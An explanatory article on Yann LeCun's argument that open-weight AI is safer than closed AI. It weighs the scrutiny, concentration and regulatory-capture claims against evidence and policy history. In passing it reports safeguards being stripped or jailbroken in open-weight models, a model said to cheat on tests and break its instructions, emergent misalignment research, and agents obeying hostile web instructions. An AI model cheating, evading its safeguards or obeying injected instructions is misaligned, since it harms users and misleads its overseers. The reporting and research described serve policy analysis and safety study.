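# Yann LeCun's case that open-source AI is safer than closed AI

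## What does LeCun claim, and on what grounds?

Yann LeCun, a French-American computer scientist, has argued since 2023 that artificial intelligence is safer when companies publish their powerful models for anyone to download than when a few companies keep them private. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, which trains large networks of artificial neurons and underlies nearly all current AI. Hinton and Bengio now consider it dangerous to release the strongest models openly, as does Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. Governments take a side in this argument whenever they decide whether to restrict a model's release.

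LeCun became known for his work at Bell Labs, where from 1988 he developed convolutional neural networks, a way of recognising images that engineers later built into driver assistance and medical scanning. He has taught at New York University since 2003. In 2013 he joined Facebook, now Meta, to set up its research laboratory FAIR, and was the company's chief AI scientist from 2018 until he left at the end of 2025. He now chairs Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs), a Paris-based company he co-founded.

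### What "open" means

An AI model of the kind in dispute consists mostly of billions of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these weights until the model predicts its training data well. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model and alter it.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own computers and lets people use the model through a website or a programming interface. It can see what users ask, ban a customer, fix a flaw for everyone overnight, or shut the model down. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the weights. Users can then run the model unmonitored, study its internals, train it further at a tiny fraction of the original cost, and share the altered copy. This lets a hospital keep patient records inside the building, but it also lets a fraudster train away the safeguards, meaning the training and filters that make a model refuse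 harmful requests. The developer cannot recall any of the copies.

"Open source" is a stricter term. It means the developer publishes the weights, the code and information about the training data, and lets anyone use, study, modify and share the result.

LeCun often says "open source" when the strict term would be "open-weight". For example, he called Llama 2 open source, though it was open-weight. Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, is a large language model (LLM), a model that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. Anyone who accepted Meta's licence could download the weights, 70 billion of them in the largest version, and build a business on them. But Meta described the training data only in general terms. The licence also barred people from using Llama's output to improve rival language models, and companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask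 Meta for permission. LeCun also left out training data when he told a US Senate hearing that September what should be freely exchanged, which NYU's *Testimony at the U.S. Senate* gives as "scientific publications, open source code, and trained models".

### What LeCun stood to gain

Meta earned nearly all its money from advertising, so giving a model away cost it few sales. Doing so took some business from OpenAI and others, because they sold access to their models. In *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), his written statement for the same hearing, LeCun told senators that an open model "creates an industry standard", and in 2023 Meta's own model was a strong candidate to become that standard. He also said that his work at Meta did not involve developing products or policies, but he did advise the company on AI strategy and was speaking as its employee.

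His interest now lies with AMI Labs, which builds world models, systems that learn from video and other sensor data how the physical world behaves and then predict what an action will lead to. On its website, AMI Labs promises AI that is "controllable and safe". The company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, largely on the bet that the firms building ever larger language models are taking the wrong approach. LeCun therefore gains when people doubt those firms, whether or not he is right about openness. Becher (2026), in *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong*, also reported LeCun's suggestion that Meta, his old employer, might become one of AMI's first customers.

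AMI Labs has mostly released papers and code. On its website, the company describes working with researchers "via open publications and open source" but makes no promise about weights. Becher describes two tracks, one for open research and tools and the other for commercially licensed products. SiliconANGLE (2026) relayed a report that the company would open-source some of its technology. In October 2026, LeCun and four colleagues, all signing as AMI researchers, published *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), which describes a planning system for simulated and real robots and links to its code. The clearest open-weight release that month in LeCun's own line of research came from Meta's FAIR, the laboratory he had left. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) lists FAIR as the home of the work, and the team published the weights of every model, up to 8 billion parameters.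 This release was larger than AMI's and came out the same week, and French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) mistakenly credits it to AMI.

AMI Labs has said fairly little about its products. Begeek's *World models* (2026) names it among the prominent firms in a field where even suppliers and partners sometimes do not know what the start-ups are planning, and suggests that the firms fear being copied. In February 2026, AMI Labs' chief executive, Alex LeBrun, said its first technology would be usable in a product in about a year. By April, according to the forecasting site FutureSearch, the company expected to have nothing to sell for about five years, so it may be quiet simply because it has little to release yet.

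LeCun's critics also have commercial interests. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models and would face less competition if governments restricted open ones. A reader who discounts LeCun's arguments because of his commercial interests should discount theirs about as much.

### The Senate testimony of September 2023

LeCun's five-page written statement for the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence hearing on 19 September 2023 is the most careful version of his case, and also the most corporate. He writes "I" when he describes his career and the state of the technology, and "we" when he speaks for Meta. He makes his central claim on Meta's behalf, writing that the company believes it is "better if AI is developed openly, rather than behind closed doors".

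He names two issues, safety and access. His safety examples, phishing and misinformation, are fairly ordinary kinds of misuse. He thinks access matters because people, companies and whole economies will increasingly depend on having good AI.

LeCun argues that if a model is released openly, outsiders can test it for weaknesses, which an open community can then fix in public view. He adds that businesses and researchers who could never afford to train such a model can build on it. Many companies would then build on a shared model instead of dozens each building their own, and he expects AI to progress "faster, more reliably, and more securely" as a result.

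LeCun's evidence comes from ordinary software. Companies and universities shared code in the 1950s and 1960s, and much of the internet runs on open-source programs such as Linux and Apache. These are real successes, but nobody can read 70 billion weights line by line the way a programmer can read a program. He gives the senators no example of an AI model that outsiders made safer.

He also makes an argument about national power. He writes that by opening its current tools, the United States can improve them faster than adversaries can obtain and build on them. But an adversary can download the files on the same day as everyone else, so the argument works only if Americans make better use of the shared model. He does not try to show that they would.

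LeCun then makes a concession that both his admirers and his critics tend to skip: "That doesn't mean that every model can or should be open sourced." He says proprietary models have a role as well, but he gives no test for which models should stay closed. He does twice limit his proposal to "current" technology, and he tells the committee that even the most powerful systems are far from human intelligence and reason poorly. A senator could have agreed with him in 2023 and still opposed the release of a much stronger model three years later.

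LeCun also asks governments to agree on common standards, including standards for red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. He praises the voluntary safety commitments that the White House had obtained from AI companies. He does not mention extinction or accuse anyone of anything.

### The Mozilla statement

In October 2023 LeCun signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* as a Meta employee. The statement eventually gathered 1,821 signatures, including those of the security expert Bruce Schneier, the Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa, and executives of companies that release open models.

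The signatories concede the main objection, that open models "come with risks and vulnerabilities" because malicious people can abuse them and unprepared developers can deploy them badly. They answer that the same is true of proprietary technology, and that public access and scrutiny have repeatedly made technology safer. They also warn that governments can concentrate power and hurt competition by rushing into the wrong kind of regulation.

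The signatories reject the idea that tight proprietary control is the *only* way to prevent society-wide harm. This is a weaker claim than saying that open models are safer than closed ones, probably because the signatories admit to differing views on how developers should manage and release open-source AI. LeCun signed the statement, but his own words are a better guide to what he believes, and they go further.

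### Four claims that come apart

Neither document contains the whole case. With the later interviews and posts added, it comes to four claims:

1. A model that many outsiders can inspect and test becomes safer than one that only its maker can examine (the scrutiny argument).
2. The greatest danger from AI is that a few companies will control it, and with it much of what people read and learn (the concentration argument).
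3. The companies that warn of catastrophe are seeking rules that would shut out open competitors (the charge of regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules they live under to their own advantage).
4. The risk that AI will wipe out humanity, or do anything close to it, is small enough to ignore.

LeCun makes the first claim in the testimony and touches on the second. The Mozilla signatories also make the first, and they come close to the second and third when they say that bad rules can concentrate power, but they don't accuse any company of wanting such rules. The fourth claim is in neither text, but LeCun makes it in interviews, most recently in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). He does not base it on AI staying weak forever, since he says in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that he has no doubt machines will some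 day match humans in every domain.

When LeCun says that open AI is "safer", he can mean two different things, and evidence for one does little to support the other. Only the scrutiny argument is about the safety of a model. The concentration argument is about the safety of a society, because a company could build a flawless model and use it to decide what a billion people read, while a country full of slightly faulty open models might still be a freer place to live. The capture charge concerns the motives of the people giving the warnings and, through those motives, the rules a society ends up with. The fourth claim is about how much is at stake in both senses.

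Suppose the fourth claim is false, and a model without its safeguards could teach an amateur to make a dangerous virus. Outsiders would still find flaws in the model, perhaps within days, and careful users would install the repaired version. But someone who wanted to make the virus would keep the old copy. Releasing the model would then be a mistake even though outside scrutiny worked as LeCun describes.

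The concentration argument holds up better. If models are powerful enough to be that dangerous, it is more alarming for a handful of companies to have sole control of them. But releasing such models openly would then carry a risk of similar size, and someone has to weigh the two.

The charge of regulatory capture doesn't settle whether the risk is real, because a company can profit from a true warning. Makers of fire doors profit from fire regulations, and fire is still a danger. If the risk is real, the motives of those who warn of it are a reason to read their proposed rules closely, but a poor reason to ignore the risk.

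So the first three claims can all hold even if the fourth is false, but none of them would then justify publishing the weights without further argument. LeCun could rely on a weaker fourth claim. To defend a particular release, he needs only to show that its marginal risk is low, meaning that it adds little harm beyond what people could already do with existing tools. The word "current" in the Senate testimony roughly limits his claim in this way. But someone would then have to make the case again for each stronger model.

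### From 2023 to 2026

LeCun's low opinion of language models has hardly changed. He told the Senate in 2023 that they had limited abilities to reason, and Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying that scaling them up would not produce human-level AI. He still defends open release, most fully in a speech at the United Nations in June 2026. Belshaw (2026) published a transcript in *On the importance of Open Source AI*. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) reported that Meta was still promoting open-source AI in August 2026, but LeCun has left the company and it no longer speaks for him.

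LeCun's tone has become much harsher. He once thanked the senators for their leadership, but in the interview with Forlini he calls Amodei "deluded" and "crazy", and describes effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with many followers in AI safety, as "super toxic". His target has also narrowed. In an October 2023 post he accused several AI executives together. In November 2026 he wrote that Amodei had for years been "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*). Anthropic replies that it never sought a ban.

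LeCun's case has changed in substance as well as tone. In 2023 he recommended openness to American senators partly as a way to keep the United States ahead of its adversaries. *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (Kitson, 2026) reports that in June 2026, after the United States had blocked foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, he told a trade fair in Paris that this was like banning the printing press. Both models were closed, and his complaint was about who was allowed to use them.

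## Does letting everyone inspect a model make it safer?

According to the scrutiny argument, when a developer publishes a model, outsiders run it, attack it and find flaws that its makers missed. They publish what they find, somebody works out a fix, and the fix spreads to everyone who uses the model. After enough rounds, the open model should have fewer flaws than a closed one that only its maker's staff can examine.

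Programmers have argued this way about software since the 1990s. Eric Raymond, who studied how volunteers built the operating system Linux, wrote in the 1997 essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Raymond meant that if enough people test a program, someone will soon run into each fault, and if enough people read the code, the repair will be obvious to one of them. LeCun drew on the same history when he cited Linux and the internet's other open programs to the senators. Joelle Pineau, a colleague at Meta, used the example of PyTorch, a free toolkit for building AI. Stanford HAI, a university institute, quotes Pineau as saying that sharing it widely improved "the quality of the work".

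The Stanford computer scientist Percy Liang (2023) fitted the argument to AI in a post of 3 November 2023, which gave three reasons why open foundation models (large models that others adapt to many uses) are "critical for AI safety":

1. Safety researchers need the weights, and ideally the training data too, because they can't see enough through a company's query service.
2. Anyone can audit an open model, and Liang thought the internet was more secure for running on software that anyone can audit.
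3. People will misuse open models, but society does better to build its defences while the stakes are low than to be surprised later by a stronger closed model.

The next day, LeCun recommended the post as a list of reasons why open AI platforms are "inherently *safer*". The third reason depends on the stakes still being low, which was fair to say in 2023.

### How well the rule works for software

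Making code public helps only if people examine it. In 2014 researchers found Heartbleed, a security flaw in OpenSSL, the open-source program that encrypted much of the web's traffic. The faulty code had been public for two years.

AI has since made it much easier to look for vulnerabilities in software. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and gave it only to selected defenders through its Project Glasswing programme. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Anthropic's report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

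Somebody still has to write a fix for each flaw people find, and users then have to install it. Raymond was writing at a time when finding the bug was the hard part.

Publishing a fix can also put users at risk for a while. Open-source programmers often post a fix before users have received the update, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested this with Firefox and GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. GLM-5.3 turned published fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each, before the updates shipped. Firefox's makers could ship updates faster. They could also keep each fix private until release day, but that would make their work less open.

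### What changes when the thing inspected is a model

Outsiders do test open models, and they find a lot. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3's hacking skills and found that it broke its instructions. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, and found its safeguards mixed. They allowed the model to help build cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' safeguards did, but GLM-5.2 seemed harder to hijack than other Chinese open models. Government institutes also test closed models, but they depend on the companies for access, whereas testing an open-weight model requires no permission.

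Raymond's rule applies less well to the next step, repair. A programmer can usually rewrite the lines that cause a fault, but a habit such as cheating on tests may be spread across billions of a model's weights, and nobody can see an obvious way to repair it. The usual remedy is more training, which may only hide the fault or create a new one, so whoever does it has to retest the whole model.

Users then have to install the fix, and whether they do depends on whom the flaw hurts. If an AI agent obeys hostile instructions hidden on a web page, the victim is the agent's owner, who will want the repaired version just as the owner of a vulnerable server wants the patch. The software analogy works well for flaws like this. But if the flaw is that the model will help write an attack, the victims are other people, and the attacker will keep the old copy.

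Amodei made this point to a Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023, two months before LeCun's Senate appearance. He said that a company that controls its model can monitor users, cut them off or change the model, but that once it has released the model, "It's entirely out of your hands," according to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Amodei was more moderate that day than LeCun's later attacks on him suggest. He said that open source is good for most of science, that smaller open models may well be worth their risks, and that even the largest ones released so far posed "relatively limited" risks. He was worried about where the trend was heading. He said there might be ways to release a model so that its safeguards were harder to get around, and that advocates of open release should be challenged to find them.

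LeCun's evidence from Linux does not meet this objection, because Linux has no safeguards that its users might want to remove.

### What researchers have learned from open weights

The argument that public scrutiny makes AI safer seems stronger for future models than for copies already released. Stephen Casper, a safety researcher, argues in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that "it's really hard to overstate" how much good open weights do by spreading power and enabling safety research. He also thinks open-weight models need different safety frameworks from those developed for closed models.

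Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o, a closed model, to write code with hidden security holes, using a service that OpenAI sells. The model then began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. So did an open-weight model, though less often. Outsiders could observe GPT-4o's behavior through OpenAI's service but could not look inside the model to find out why it had changed.

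In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in an open-weight model with 14 billion weights. They found a single pattern in its internal activity that accompanied the malicious answers. Cancelling out the pattern removed most of the bad behaviour, and the same pattern also worked on versions they had spoiled with different training data. OpenAI staff reported something similar inside GPT-4o that month. So the discovery did not require open weights, but without them only staff at the company whose model had the problem could have made it.

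*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) took on something close to Amodei's challenge. The researchers removed text about dangerous biology from the training data so that the model never learned it, instead of teaching a finished model to refuse questions about it. They trained models of 6.9 billion weights and then tried to put the knowledge back. The safeguard withstood 300 million tokens (word fragments) of retraining, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards could, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But a filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it, for instance through a search tool. The models were also tiny by 2026 standards.

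Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that researchers need a model's training data, as well as its weights, to find out how it picked up a bias, and that most developers of open-weight models don't release this data.

All this work can make later models safer, closed ones included. It does nothing to the copies that people have already downloaded.

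### LeCun's answer on misuse

LeCun responds to the worry about misuse by arguing that attackers won't be able to keep up. In December 2023 he told Wired that a bad actor would need 2,000 GPUs (the chips that run AI) where nobody would detect them, and that rivals would trail by years. After that it would be "my good AI against your bad AI", and the faster side would win. He repeated the phrase to TIME the next month and said that opening AI up as widely as possible speeds up progress "so that the bad guys always trail behind".

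2,000 GPUs is a reasonable figure for *training* a model. Meta reported that the largest version of Llama 2 took about 1.7 million hours of computing on Nvidia's A100 chips. That would take about five weeks on 2,000 of those chips and more than 24 years on a single server with eight.

But someone who downloads a model doesn't have to train it. A model with a trillion weights, 14 times the size of Llama 2, takes up 500 gigabytes when each weight is stored at 4 bits. It can run on one server with eight 80-gigabyte A100s, which have 640 gigabytes of memory in total. The open-weight Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). At 4 bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes and would need three such servers. A criminal could rent three servers without anyone noticing, and anyone who has the weights can also remove the safeguards.

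The best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by months, which counts against the claim that rivals would trail by years. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the delay from the first day a public closed model scored as high as the open model on a benchmark. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier gaps were also short. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025 despite American limits on chip exports, was 130 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

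The gap between open and closed models is wider in hacking, where misuse is a more immediate worry. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reported for Epoch AI in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 scored about as well as the best closed models had half a year earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested GLM-5.2 and found it four to seven months behind. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares that with six to ten months for earlier open models, so the gap seems to be shrinking.

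These gaps are all measured against models that the public can use or that testers have seen. The leading companies have stronger private models, so the true gap is longer by an unknown amount, though it would have to be much longer to reach "years".

This supports LeCun's wider case. A hospital or government that refuses to depend on OpenAI or Anthropic gives up only a few months of progress, so open models are competitive. But the short gap weakens his case on misuse. If open models were years behind, an attacker who downloaded one would face defenders with much better technology. With a gap of half a year, defenders have only that long to prepare before attackers can download a comparable model. In 2026 they had about five months between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and the report by Fasano and colleagues that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, was also good at building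 attacks by itself.

Another difficulty with "My good AI against your bad AI" is that when a company publishes its weights, good and bad users get the same AI on the same day. Defenders got their head start in 2026 because Anthropic held a model back, which is the opposite of what LeCun recommends. He can still reply that defenders have more people, money and computers, and that openness lets all of them work on the problem, not only the few a company picks. Fasano and colleagues, who work for a closed-model company, agree that GLM-5.3 can help defenders too. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Nathan Lambert (2026) looked back on a month with so many critical flaws that people called it "Black October". Extra people and money were going into patching the internet, and emergency responders were stretched. Lambert thought this looked like "the system working".

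### How much harm does a release add?

Counting everything bad that a person could do with an open model exaggerates the danger, since much of it was already possible. In a policy brief, *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) therefore asked about marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add beyond that of closed models and older technology. They thought the evidence for it was then "quite limited". The following year, Kapoor and colleagues published a checklist for assessing marginal risk. They argued that anyone who claims open models are dangerous should name the threat, say how serious it already is and what defences exist, show what the model adds, ask how hard the addition would be to defend against, and state their assumptions. Few of the studies they checked did all of this.

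LeCun reasoned the same way in the interview with TIME. He cited an experiment by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which had found that the language models of the time gave no measurable help to people planning a biological attack. He said they could get the same information from Google. He added that future systems "are a different story."

By 2023, people had already used open models to make vast numbers of sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?*, which some of the researchers behind the policy brief wrote for AI as Normal Technology, reported this harm but called the biological and cyber risks overstated. At Amodei's hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal described a group that had altered the image model Stable Diffusion to make such images.

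The evidence on cyberattacks has changed since then. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's protected models. Anthropic profits from that comparison, but CAISI, which has no products to sell, found a similar weakness in GLM-5.2. These findings and Lee's Firefox attacks make it hard to maintain that open models add little to what a search engine offers. However, the results come from laboratory tests rather than real crimes.

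Records of crimes committed with open models will always be scarce, because nobody monitors their use. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations. The case shows that criminals misuse closed models too, which lowers the marginal risk of open ones. It also illustrates Amodei's 2023 point, since Anthropic noticed the hackers and banned their accounts. If they had run an open model on their own servers, its developer would not have seen what they were doing.

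The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts helped to write, came out that February. It agrees with Amodei that open-weight models' safeguards are easier to remove, their misuse is harder to trace, and their release is permanent. It finds that criminals and state-backed hackers already use AI in their work, but leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more from it. It was finished before Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 existed.

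Marginal risk also has a weakness as a guide to policy, because each release changes the baseline for the next. GLM-5.3 may add only a little to what GLM-5.2 could do, and its successor only a little more, so every release can pass the test while the total danger keeps rising. To avoid this, a government would have to compare each new model with a fixed baseline, such as what an amateur could do in 2023, and LeCun has not proposed one.

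At least one open developer has started to limit a model's dangerous abilities before releasing it. Moonshot measured how well Kimi K3.1 Pro could write working attacks and deliberately reduced that ability. It announced this in October 2026, before releasing the weights, and Maier noted that nobody outside the company could check its figures. Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. Anyone can now test whether it did what it said, but people with a few servers can also try to train the ability back in.

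## Would openness stop a few companies from controlling AI?

LeCun wrote in October 2023 that the prospect of a few companies controlling AI "is what keeps me up at night", according to The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*.

### Why LeCun wants many assistants

LeCun gave his reasons in his June 2026 speech at the United Nations' Open Source Week in New York. According to Belshaw's transcript, he said that people with a question now ask an AI assistant instead of going to a library or a primary source. He expected people to take assistants everywhere in smart glasses and similar devices, which would hear what their owners hear and eventually see what they see. Most of what people learn would then reach them through AI. Every AI system is biased, he said, so if a handful of American and Chinese companies make all the assistants, their biases will affect what everyone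 learns. He argued that people therefore need a wide choice of assistants "for the same reason we need a high diversity of the press".

Most countries can't afford to train a leading language model, but a government or university can afford to adapt an open-weight one to local material. LeCun concluded that open platforms are the only way to get enough variety. Vaughan-Nichols (2026) reported in *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward* that delegates from Morocco, Sierra Leone and Jamaica agreed with him.

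His premise about bias is hard to dispute. Even Amodei has written that no provider's model is "fully politically balanced in every reply". Access to a closed model can also end suddenly. That June, an American order against foreign use of two Anthropic models froze them overnight, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). A foreign hospital that relied on one of them would have lost it, but no government can switch off a model that the hospital has already downloaded.

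LeCun's argument is weaker when it moves from open weights to real variety. He told his audience that "people will just use the best system that's around", so open assistants have to be about as good as closed ones. That seems achievable with a gap of only a few months. But a hundred assistants adapted from one model may share its blind spots, much as a hundred newspapers would if they all printed the same agency reports.

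### Project Tapestry

LeCun's own remedy is for many countries to train a model together. He helped to start Project Tapestry after leaving Meta, and he is chief science advisor to the AI Alliance, the non-profit coalition that runs it. The plan works roughly like this:

1. Each partner receives a copy of the same base model.
2. It trains that copy on its own data, using its own computers.
3. It sends the changed weights to a central team, which merges everyone's into one model. The simplest way to merge them is to average each weight across the partners.
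4. The partners take back the merged model and start again. Any of them can also adapt it into a version that it owns outright.

Sensitive data never leaves the partner that holds it, so a national archive can contribute without handing over its files. This doesn't guarantee secrecy, because models sometimes memorise passages of their training text.

About 30 researchers and partners planned the work in Paris in May 2026, according to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report*. On 1 September the *Project Tapestry* page announced the first result, that four sites in India, Australia and the United States had trained shared models by exchanging only weights. The other sites carried on when one lost its connection. But when the team halved the number of merges and kept total training the same, the result was about a third worse. The Indian site had more computing power than the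 Australian one, finished training on its data first, and merged only a couple of its partner's updates. Partners with unequal computing power may therefore find it hard to learn equally from each other.

Another finding is more of a problem for LeCun's argument. When the team trained a model further on material from particular cultures, its answers to surveys about values changed, but its behaviour in open-ended use did not change significantly. If that holds for larger models, a country could adapt an open model to pass a questionnaire on national values and still get an assistant that behaves much like the original. This is an early result, and the team has made it a main question for the next stage.

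Tapestry is also a long way from competing with anyone. The partners hope to train a small model from scratch by the end of 2026 and to attempt a leading model from summer 2027 at the earliest, if they find the money, data and computers. Until then they may build on someone else's published model, according to the AI Alliance's technical site. In that case they would start out dependent on a large developer, which is the problem they set out to solve.

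### Depending on a sponsor

LeCun concedes that publishing weights does not distribute control. "Most of the world downloads the result," he says on the AI Alliance's page. "Almost no one shapes the process." The company that trains the model still chooses its data and objectives. David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West went further in a 2024 Nature article, arguing that openness alone does little to reduce the dominance of firms that own the computing power, and can even increase it.

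The history of software partly supports each side. LeCun correctly reminded the UN that companies such as Sun Microsystems sold the proprietary machines and operating systems behind the early web, and that cheap hardware running open-source programs then wiped them out. But many businesses now run those programs on computers they rent from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, so the industry has become concentrated again, this time in the supply of computing.

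Something similar could happen with AI. A small organisation can rent enough servers to run a large open-weight model for its staff, but it can't serve a whole country that way, let alone train the model's successor.

Developing a successor to an open model requires a sponsor, and Meta shows how quickly a sponsor can change its mind. At a Paris trade fair in June 2026, LeCun recalled that Meta's leaders had argued every week over whether to open Llama 2, until the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, decided to do it. That decision made possible the whole industry of start-ups that French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* says followed.

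In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. In April 2026 the company released its new model, Muse Spark, without the weights. By June, French Tech Journal was reporting that Meta had "clammed up" and that Chinese laboratories now led in open models. LeCun had also tried to interest Meta's leaders in a shared global model, but he told the UN that the idea "didn't quite fly".

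Users kept the models they had already downloaded, because a developer can't take back its weights. Amodei complains about this, but for users it is a guarantee. They did lose access to the next model, which is a serious loss in a field where the best systems change every few months. Other companies soon filled the gap, so strong open models were still available in 2026. But most of those companies were Chinese, and LeCun had warned in 2023 about control by a few firms in China as well as on the American West Coast.

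So openness gives users an alternative if a company slants its assistant or triples its prices. The risk of losing customers to an open rival may restrain the company. But that alternative lasts only while some rich company or government sees an advantage in giving models away.

### The printing press

LeCun compares restrictions on AI to restrictions on printing. He told the UN that limiting access to AI for security reasons was like limiting the printing press in the 15th century, and called it "medieval obscurantism". He said in Paris the same month that the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire had resisted the press, but that it still brought mass literacy, the Enlightenment and the end of feudalism.

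When LeCun made the comparison in Wired in December 2023, the magazine's editors added a historical caveat. It needs one because historians doubt that the Ottomans ever banned printing outright. Jewish printers were working in Constantinople by the 1490s. The sultan didn't license a press for books in Arabic script until 1727, but the supposed decrees against printing are known only from later reports, and weak demand and concern for scribes' livelihoods may explain much of the delay.

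The comparison captures the danger of letting an authority decide who can have access to knowledge, but it fits the use of AI better than its production. A printer needed a workshop and some capital, and by 1500 there were presses in more than 200 European towns, but only a few organisations can train a leading model. Unlike a book, a hacking model can also break into a computer by itself, so people who restrict one may be trying to prevent break-ins rather than suppress ideas, as a book ban does.

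### The charge of regulatory capture

LeCun thinks companies could also gain control through regulation, if governments write safety rules that open developers can't meet. In a post on X on 29 October 2023, quoted by DailyAI, he wrote that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He warned that if they succeeded, open-source AI would be "regulated out of existence".

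He was replying to Max Tegmark, a physicist who had campaigned for a pause in AI research. He told Tegmark that "You, Geoff, and Yoshua" were giving ammunition to people lobbying for a ban on open research. The Decoder wrongly said he was addressing Hinton and Bengio, and named OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever where LeCun had named Amodei. LeCun was accusing the executives of seeking an advantage, and the academics only of helping them.

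Hassabis denied it two days later. In an interview carried in NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim*, he said AI posed risks through misinformation and bias, misuse, and systems that humans could not control, and that governments should prepare before the worst of them arrived. He also said misuse raised questions about who should have access to these systems. These remarks explain his motive, but they do not address LeCun's point that access rules would restrict open models most.

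LeCun repeated the charge in November 2025, after Anthropic published its report on state-linked hackers who had used Claude for espionage. Senator Chris Murphy responded to the report by calling for tougher regulation. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* reports that LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to frighten people into accepting rules that would shut out open competitors. The report would be an odd way to argue for restricting open models, since the hackers had used Anthropic's own closed model.

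LeCun went further on 22 November 2026, in a post with a video of Amodei testifying in Congress. He wrote that Amodei had been exaggerating dangers "since GPT-2" so that governments would outlaw open models and Amodei "would stay in control". Faisal reports that the post had nearly a million views by the next morning. The video shows the Senate hearing of 25 July 2023, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 noted in *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026), so it is not evidence of what Amodei wants now.

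OpenAI built the language model GPT-2 in 2019, when Amodei was the company's research director. OpenAI at first held back the full version because it feared that people would flood the internet with false news. LeCun has a fair point here, because Cornell researchers later rated the credibility of the full version's writing at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for a version about half its size that was already public, according to the Chinese news site ifeng.com. But OpenAI published the full model that November, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to make open models illegal.

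### What the companies did

Companies' actions are better evidence than their posts, and California provided a good test in 2024. Its legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill covering AI models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, test whether the models could cause mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage, and be able to shut down the copies they controlled. The state could have sued developers who failed to take reasonable care.

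Google and OpenAI opposed the bill, though they should have welcomed it if, as LeCun had claimed, they were seeking such rules to protect themselves. Anthropic, the third company he had accused, asked for changes, got several of them, and then wrote that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill. Meta opposed it, as did LeCun, who thought companies would stop publishing their models if developers were liable for what others did with them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

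LeCun's concern had some basis, but the bill would not have covered small companies or even Llama 3.1, the largest open model Meta had released by then. Training Llama 3.1 took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations, well under half the bill's threshold.

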